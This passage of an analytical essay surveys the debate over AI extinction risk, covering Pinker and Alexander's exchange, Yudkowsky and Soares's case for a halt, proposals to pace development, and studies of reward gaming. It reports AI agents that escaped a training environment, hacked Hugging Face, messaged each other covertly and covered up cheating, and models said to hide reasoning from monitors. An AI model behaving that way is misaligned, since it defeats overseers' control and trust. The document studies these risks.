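Sceptics can accept the circling boat, the flipped block and the theorems about proxies without seeing them as evidence of a coming catastrophe. They argue that new technologies have faults, which engineers find and remove. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this case to a wide audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in the autumn of 2026 he defended it against Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone.

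Alexander began the exchange in September by challenging Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on his blog. In November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls most of the scenarios behind such figures "preposterous".

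Pinker also distrusts the way people who worry about extinction reason. In a statement that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning by adding one dubious assumption after another. Carlsmith's six premises form such a chain, although Carlsmith assigned a probability to each.

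### Bad products get fixed

Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* treats AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, design to meet several conditions at once, test before use and keep adjusting afterwards. Pinker quotes Stuart Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Russell, who is far more worried about AI than Pinker, meant this as a standard for AI research to meet, while Pinker took it as a description of how engineers already work.

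Much of the argument's force comes from commercial incentives. Training may favour whatever scores well on the proxy, but customers judge a product by its results. Nobody would buy a racing program that circles a lagoon instead of finishing the race, and Amazon abandoned its hiring tool. A company whose software assistant deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer, so it has good reason to find the fault first.

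However, buyers' judgement is also a proxy, because they punish only the faults that they notice and that hurt them. The recommendation systems that learned to serve extremist material were excellent products for advertisers, and most of the harm fell on other people.

An incident in July 2026 was a harder test of this argument. OpenAI had meant to isolate a large group of its agents from one another in a training environment. The agents found ways to communicate and, in pursuit of a testing goal, broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the people in charge of such systems are to blame because they encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that attempts to debunk these incidents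 usually point to poor programming or bad security, and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

Bad security may well be the right diagnosis. But step 1 of the argument concerns conduct, not volition, and the Hugging Face agents did pursue their objective by means nobody intended. (The Breakthrough authors half agree, since they think software can do terrible damage without being autonomous at all.)

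Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' attack on another company until Hugging Face told it. This detail should trouble sceptics most, because engineers can't fix a fault they haven't found, and OpenAI is one of the richest developers in the world. OpenAI then let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate, but restricted what it could examine. That would not be normal practice after a bridge collapse. Still, somebody did find the fault, the stakes were low compared with the disasters people fear, and other developers could learn from it. The record so far fits the sceptical view that correction works but comes late. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a system can do before it is corrected.

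### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter is that people who use the word "superintelligence" picture intelligence as a quantity of power. They place animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on a single scale, then extend it to omniscience. Pinker sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, and it can learn more only by observation and experiment. On this view, a program's skill at chess doesn't show that it would be good at politics, and a brilliant drug designer still has to wait for the results of clinical trials.

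Case studies offer some support for physical limits of this sort. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined three routes by which AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times's summary of their paper, they could not rule extinction out, but all three routes needed human action, and anyone attempting it would still have to overcome significant constraints.

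Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, which is all his argument needs. He argues that if each generation improves on the last, one will eventually surpass humans. He reminds Pinker that in 2022 they both took part in an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 had, for example, failed to add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. A year later Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially,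 and pointed out that they could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Alexander also offers evidence that abilities rise together, since Pinker could be wrong about trophies and still be right about intelligence. Models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in any of these. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests that range from grammar to software engineering. A model's overall level therefore has a correlation of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) with its score on a typical test, and can be used to predict that score with a typical error a little under half the spread between models.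 Psychologists have found weaker versions of the same pattern in people, other primates and rats.

The tendency of models' scores to rise together is good evidence that abilities don't develop independently, but weaker evidence of a single underlying power. Models differ greatly in how much data and computing went into them, and more of both helps with nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the skills had little else in common. The result also doesn't cover abilities that nobody has tested, such as keeping power against organised resistance.

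Alexander grants that present systems are uneven, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. He expects them to overtake people even at their weak points if improvement continues. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so at or below the human level. To make the point, he cites a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

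The joke refutes the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiment. That point seems to me the stronger half of his argument, though it applies much more in some cases than in others.

Testing a new medicine takes patients and months of waiting, whereas an AI system can test a new attack on software thousands of times a day. So the need to experiment protects people best against schemes that involve biology or heavy industry, and hardly at all against hacking.

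### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's other well-known objection is that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a desire for dominance because they evolved by competing with one another, whereas AI is designed by engineers, who have no reason to give it that desire.

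Defenders of the argument agree with nearly all of this. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off even though it has no interest in ruling anyone. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the argument requires "competence aimed at a goal", not consciousness or a desire for domination. If goals are independent of intelligence, as Pinker holds, intelligence does not guarantee good goals either.

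Pinker's case is stronger when he attacks the assumption that the machine would pursue a single goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that consumes everything, including human bodies, to make more paperclips. Pinker answers that engineers build products to satisfy many conditions at once, and that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. A system that must weigh paperclips against cost, the law and its owner's instructions has much less reason to consume the planet's iron. Thorstad also doubts that a system would seize power just because power is useful for many goals. How closely trained systems resemble Omohundro's robot depends on what training produces, not on how intelligence is defined.

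### Machines that understand what people mean

Pinker also found the paperclip story incoherent, because it requires a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that its owner did not want that. In 2018 the machine was imaginary, but language models have since provided evidence for his argument.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, argues that language agents make such a catastrophe less likely. A language agent is a program built around a language model. It stores its goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences, and consults them when it decides what to do next. One of the paper's examples is a simulated town inhabited by such agents. The town's makers told one character, in English, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and did not have to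 write a formula that gave points for a good one. She invited others, they passed the news on, and several turned up.

If agents work like this, the two faults behind step 1 of the argument should both shrink. Developers can state a goal in words, including everything a sensible listener would take for granted, so they no longer need a crude number to stand in for it. The agent is also less likely to learn a substitute for the goal, because it consults a written statement of it. People can also read the agent's plans. The example of a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room seems outdated, because language models already encode the fact that people don't want their vases broken. GPT-4o's sensible answer to Russell's cancer story supports the same conclusion.

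Carlsmith's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it applies here too. A tax adviser who finds a loophole generally understands what the legislature intended. Developers now also train language models heavily by reward, for example by whether the models' code passes a set of tests. This brings back the proxies that plain English was supposed to replace. GPT-5-mini understands English but still gamed text versions of the tomato garden and the boat race.

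The Hugging Face agents are a more serious example. According to the Breakthrough Journal, they violated instructions, communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. A cover-up is hard to explain if the system has no grasp of what its overseers would object to. The agents' messages also show the limits of being able to read a system's plans. Singal describes notes they left for one another in file names, including one that asked another agent to accept its own permanent deletion for the sake of the task. The notes were in something close to English, but OpenAI did not act on them in time.

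The argument from language understanding refutes stories about a literal-minded genie, so nobody should still rely on them. But it does not show that a system which understands its instructions will follow them when its training has rewarded something else.

### How fast technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the institutions around AI rather than the machine itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slow process in which people adopt the products and organisations and laws adapt to them. Factory owners got little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned whole factories around them. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults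 had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They expect the process to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. A system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anybody gave it important ones, so a machine that misread its instructions, as the paperclip maximizer does, would fail long before it controlled a factory. They also deny that people must outwit a system to control it. Engineers already limit what software may access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. For these reasons they would rather make society better at absorbing failures than restrict who may have the technology. This position is more careful than the old complaint that it is too early to worry, because it includes work to do now.

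Narayanan and Kapoor argue that medicine is right to adopt AI slowly, and they cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Many hospitals had already adopted it by then, so this safety-critical field was less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

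Other institutions are quicker to adopt AI. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, objects that governments have begun using plainly unreliable AI in war. Criminals and hostile states don't wait for a regulator either. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* lists recent disclosures by Anthropic that Iran had used the company's AI in attacks on American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to make biological weapons.

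More seriously, some dangers do not depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training, and no hospital or bank had installed them. They got out through the developer's own computers. Slow diffusion limits how soon owners will let a system run the power grid, but it does much less to limit what a system can do without permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their view. In a guide to the essay, published later in 2025, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they and some of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement agreeing, among other things, that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a strong form of general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. After these concessions, the dispute is much more about whether such systems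 are close than about whether they would be dangerous.

### Who gains from the warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. As the story spread, critics asked why anybody should believe the industry about its own product. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, advised readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution because it is not the most trustworthy source on where the technology is going.

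An essay in the British magazine Prospect goes further and objects to how the debate is framed. It argues that the industry's optimists and pessimists both proclaim the technology's power, and that journalists receive both with awe. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains that critics are ignored or put in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears that regulation designed around an imagined future will neglect the companies that hold power now. The essay is concerned with harms that already exist, including the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs. The dispute dates back at least to March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the reaction to the letter as evidence of an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned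 with present harms and those concerned with future ones.

GZERO Media suggests two commercial motives for the warnings. It points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a product that might end the world sounds powerful. It adds that a slower pace would suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. Both motives may be real, but commercial interest is very hard to test as an explanation if it accounts equally well for boasting and for calls for restraint.

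Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the marketing theory doesn't make commercial sense, because the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. The article notes that individual whistleblowers can profit from book deals and podcasts, but that is a motive for leaving the company and criticizing it. The Los Angeles Times reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus also mentioned existential risks to humanity, but this is poor evidence for either side because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

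Many people who share the worry have little to gain from it financially. Turing and Wiener voiced it before there was an AI industry. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), cited in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median respondent gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a probability of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Some people also have an interest in playing down the worry. Singal remarks that Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic.

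The charge of hype does justify giving less weight to an insider who says "more than 10%" without explaining why, since outsiders have little basis for judging the estimate. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, notes that such figures vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives her examples: nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The events and dates differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Véliz suspects the lower figure is nearer the truth and concludes that the forecasters are "clueless", while Vermeer calls such estimates prophecies.

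If nobody can estimate the probability, though, nobody can justifiably call it negligible. A speaker's motives affect how far to trust them, but the case for a danger has to be judged on evidence that outsiders can examine, such as the behaviour of the agents in July. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that even Marcus, who has mocked the industry's promises for years, found Coxon's account plausible, though he thought Coxon exaggerated how soon the danger would come. Marcus's own complaint is about the effects of the warnings, which could be harmful even if every warning were correct. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity and made governments covet it by announcing that language models would soon transform the world.

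### What Pinker concedes

Pinker similarly observes that many leaders of the race to release products came from the circles that had long warned about the risks. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on his September letter, he also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release their products.

The second admission weakens his case more than the first. His 2018 argument relied on engineers testing a system before they use it, and reckless companies don't do that. He can still argue, and does, that the remedy is better engineering. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without adequate constraints. He wants to address these through careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks talk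 of doomsday gets in the way.

Alexander worries about unconstrained agents too, and he would welcome nearly everything on that list. He also wants better safety research, but he doubts that it can keep up with AI development at the present pace, so he wants an international agreement to slow that development down.

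## The case that preparation is not enough and development must slow or stop

Alexander is one of many people who accept the danger but doubt that research alone will address it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the most uncompromising of them, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They tried preparation first. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. For years its staff did the kind of early technical work that Piper called for. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public campaigning because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

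### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well. Developers therefore grow such a system more than they build it, and nobody installs a goal in it. Like Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, they point out that training can't distinguish a system with the intended aims from one that has other aims but behaves the same way.

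They then argue that the resulting aims will differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can foresee. Like Carlsmith, they draw on human evolution, using the taste for sugar as their example. People have this taste because natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People later used chemistry to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An observer who knew exactly what selection had favoured would not have predicted diet drinks. Similarly, an AI's preferences could appear to match its developers' wishes while its options resembled those in training, then diverge from them once it could create new options.

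Such preferences could be fatal to humanity without being hostile. On this view, a world full of free and healthy people would best satisfy very few of them, and a superintelligence would have other uses for the planet's matter and energy. It would also be expected to win any conflict with humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot count on finding the fault in testing and retraining the system. Developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, because a failure on a stronger system would leave nobody to study it. But the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to win. That system will differ from every system tested before it in at least one important way, because it will have a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but nobody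 can fly up to replace a valve, and experienced teams have lost probes to small faults.

Engineers are much less likely to succeed when they have only one attempt. Suppose a safety method has a 30% chance of working on each try, and failed tries do no lasting harm. Ten independent tries raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Pinker's engineers, who test and keep adjusting, get much of their reliability from the later tries.

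Yudkowsky and Soares want development of advanced AI to stop everywhere, because there would be no second attempt after a failure. They propose a treaty that would put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force. A pause would not in itself solve the problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter researchers might then solve it.

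### Objections to the argument

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, objects that arguments of this kind rest on an unstated assumption that the system is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* answers that this is a carefully argued conclusion, and that a system with complicated preferences could still behave like a ruthless sociopath. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for it, but they rely heavily on the analogy with evolution, and developers have advantages that evolution lacked. For instance, developers can examine a model's internals and change its training when they dislike what they find.

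Other critics doubt that there will be only one attempt. Developers release stronger models every few months and can learn from each release what goes wrong. Some failures have been serious but survivable, and OpenAI seems to have learned from one of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

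But the lessons came from systems that could not have won, and they may not carry over to more capable ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), a researcher says that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many present safety schemes will then "go out the window". Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had already hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, developers will learn less from watching how models behave as the models improve.

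The claim that there is only a single attempt is most convincing in a modest form. There will be a first occasion when a system could take over if it tried, and no earlier test can fully reproduce it. How much that occasion differs from those tests depends on how gradually abilities grow and whether people have trustworthy systems of similar strength to help them. A single attempt can also succeed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first try, after many rehearsals that stopped short of landing. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research is closer to alchemy than to rocketry, because nobody can say what most of a model's billions of numbers do. That is a good reason for alarm but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of failure, since people who don't understand a system can't be sure that it will fail either.

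Gowers came to the book as a newcomer, having put off reading it for fear that it would oblige him to do something. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian. He finished the book within a day of receiving a copy and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He is still far too uncertain to urge any particular view of the risk on his readers, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. Its founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, wants both better theory and a treaty to slow AI, and admits that the treaty would probably do far more good, especially in the short term.

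People who reject the book's near-certainty can still want a halt. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he says, somebody would close it immediately. The comparison is fair even at the lower figures, but no single country can stop everyone else from building AI the way a city can close a bridge on its own and reroute traffic.

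### Slowing down so that safety work can keep up

Soares made the bridge comparison in response to a much milder proposal. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta (Nolan, 2026). The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that the systems' abilities might then outpace people's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

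The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the statement and Soares's criticism of it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both their companies endorsed it. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signers included many senior people. Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but objected to the suggestion that people could use the time for "security measures" and "oversight", which he thinks would be futile once machines were rapidly improving themselves.

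Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September exposed a similar disagreement inside the company. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He said Anthropic's staff understand the risk but carry on because they think somebody less careful would otherwise build advanced AI first, which he called a "hubristic gamble". Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might also require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

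Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In the same exchange, he put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% and said Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Both men thought the danger was grave, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They disagreed about whether someone who sees such a danger should keep working at a company building the technology.

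Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had shown a degree of misalignment that would be catastrophic in more capable agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

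Amodei does not want to halt training. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed laws that would include a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Amodei again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

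The sequel came out on 30 November, six days after Mills's article. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common each view is. One idea under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson said this "doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports the point, because the agents involved had not been released. A ban on release would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a model that escapes during training.

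Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

### The case against slowing

A company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down.

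Whether this describes governments too depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, extinction at −1,000, and a world without superintelligence at 0. If its rival has verifiably stopped, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of extinction is below about 1%. If the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, racing is worthwhile at almost any level of danger, provided that a second racer adds little to the risk, because the country faces the danger either way and might win. Governments that took the danger seriously would therefore want to stop if they could check on each other, and would otherwise want to race.

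Neither the US nor the Chinese government sounded ready to stop. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, a policy described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and this makes agreement harder. However, he notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would commit the two governments to much less than a treaty, but it suggests they can cooperate on something.

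Delay would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 20 million deaths, about 0.25% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.25 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who puts the risk at 10%, but the delay would achieve it only if people can use the year to make AI safer.

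That is uncertain, because researchers can't experiment on systems nobody has built. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, since the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models excellent subjects and wants time to study them. Their value as subjects is also a reason to study them for longer before building the next ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never says whether he would accept a pause that bound every relevant party, or why he believes AI can be built safely.

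Fist and Khan are more reluctant to slow AI development in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, which they wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They aren't sure automated research would speed up progress much, because a shortage of computing power might hold it back. They recommend measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated, and they hope good preparation would let people manage the risks while AI advanced and spread faster than it does today.

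### How much time would be enough

Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect any amount of work by today's researchers on today's methods to be enough. These disagreements about what preparation can achieve probably explain much of the gap between a risk estimate a little above 10% and one above 90%, since each estimate already includes a guess about whether safety work will succeed.

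Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and has estimated how much time Amodei's measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60–90 days before helping to build better ones | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| New models wait 14 days, as Anthropic has agreed to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

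Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks that is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Still, if they are roughly right, the measures would not provide the year or two that Amodei says he needs unless regulators extended the waiting period substantially, as his proposal would allow.

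Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. This plan also needs preparation, because neither government is likely to stop based on a promise it cannot verify. The employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacks the tools to pace AI development.

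## Whether gaming of objectives worsens and spreads as systems improve

How much time people need to prepare depends partly on whether systems game their objectives more or less as they improve. Defenders of the argument, such as Carlsmith, expect gaming to become more inventive and harder to catch. Sceptics such as Pinker expect it to fade as systems understand people better and companies correct problems.

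These predictions could both be partly right, because clumsy cheating could die out while subtle cheating grew. Both sides would then expect the cheating rate to fall on some tests. A measured rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence for either prediction unless we also know how the researchers checked for cheating and whether the model could detect the checks.

### Early measurements on simpler systems

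Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river. They wrote nine flawed rewards and made the agents more capable, mostly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. With five of the nine rewards, the more capable agents did worse at the intended task.

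In the clearest case, the network drove a few cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the cars on the ramp never completed their journeys.

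On four of the nine rewards, performance on the real task dropped suddenly like this. To an engineer who had tested only the smaller networks, the flawed reward would have seemed to work, and no trend would have pointed to the drop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar concern, listing among its limitations that models' propensities might change suddenly with scale.

These results also give sceptics some support, because on the other four rewards greater ability did no such harm. One of them rewarded the Atari plane for surviving a long time while shooting very little. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start. So whether ability makes a flawed reward more dangerous depends on the flaw. Pan and colleagues predicted that gaming would become more pronounced "in the absence of countermeasures",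 but Pinker argues that engineers do take them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers heavily optimize a language model against an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored its answers.

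They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under reinforcement learning it followed

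R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas the true reward rises at first, because α outweighs the term that grows with distance. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the answers are no better than before optimization. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the peak, the proxy's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

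Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for samples of up to 60,000. Best-of-n optimizes gently, so sampling sixty times as many answers increases d by only about 30%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao's experiment as the closest precedent for its own attempt to work out how much performance is achievable before the decline.

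The decline in true reward is important because it would not occur if the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, as in the simplest version of the selection arithmetic. The true reward would then still rise, but more slowly than the score.

Two of Gao's other findings favour the sceptics. Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, led to better true scores, so a better proxy can withstand more optimisation. And a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their highest true score at nearly the same distance from the starting model, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. Pan's larger networks behaved worse, perhaps because they could discover new strategies in a simulated world, while Gao's models only wrote answers to prompts. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes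 of language model, and called this part of their work brief.

### Cheating by models that know better

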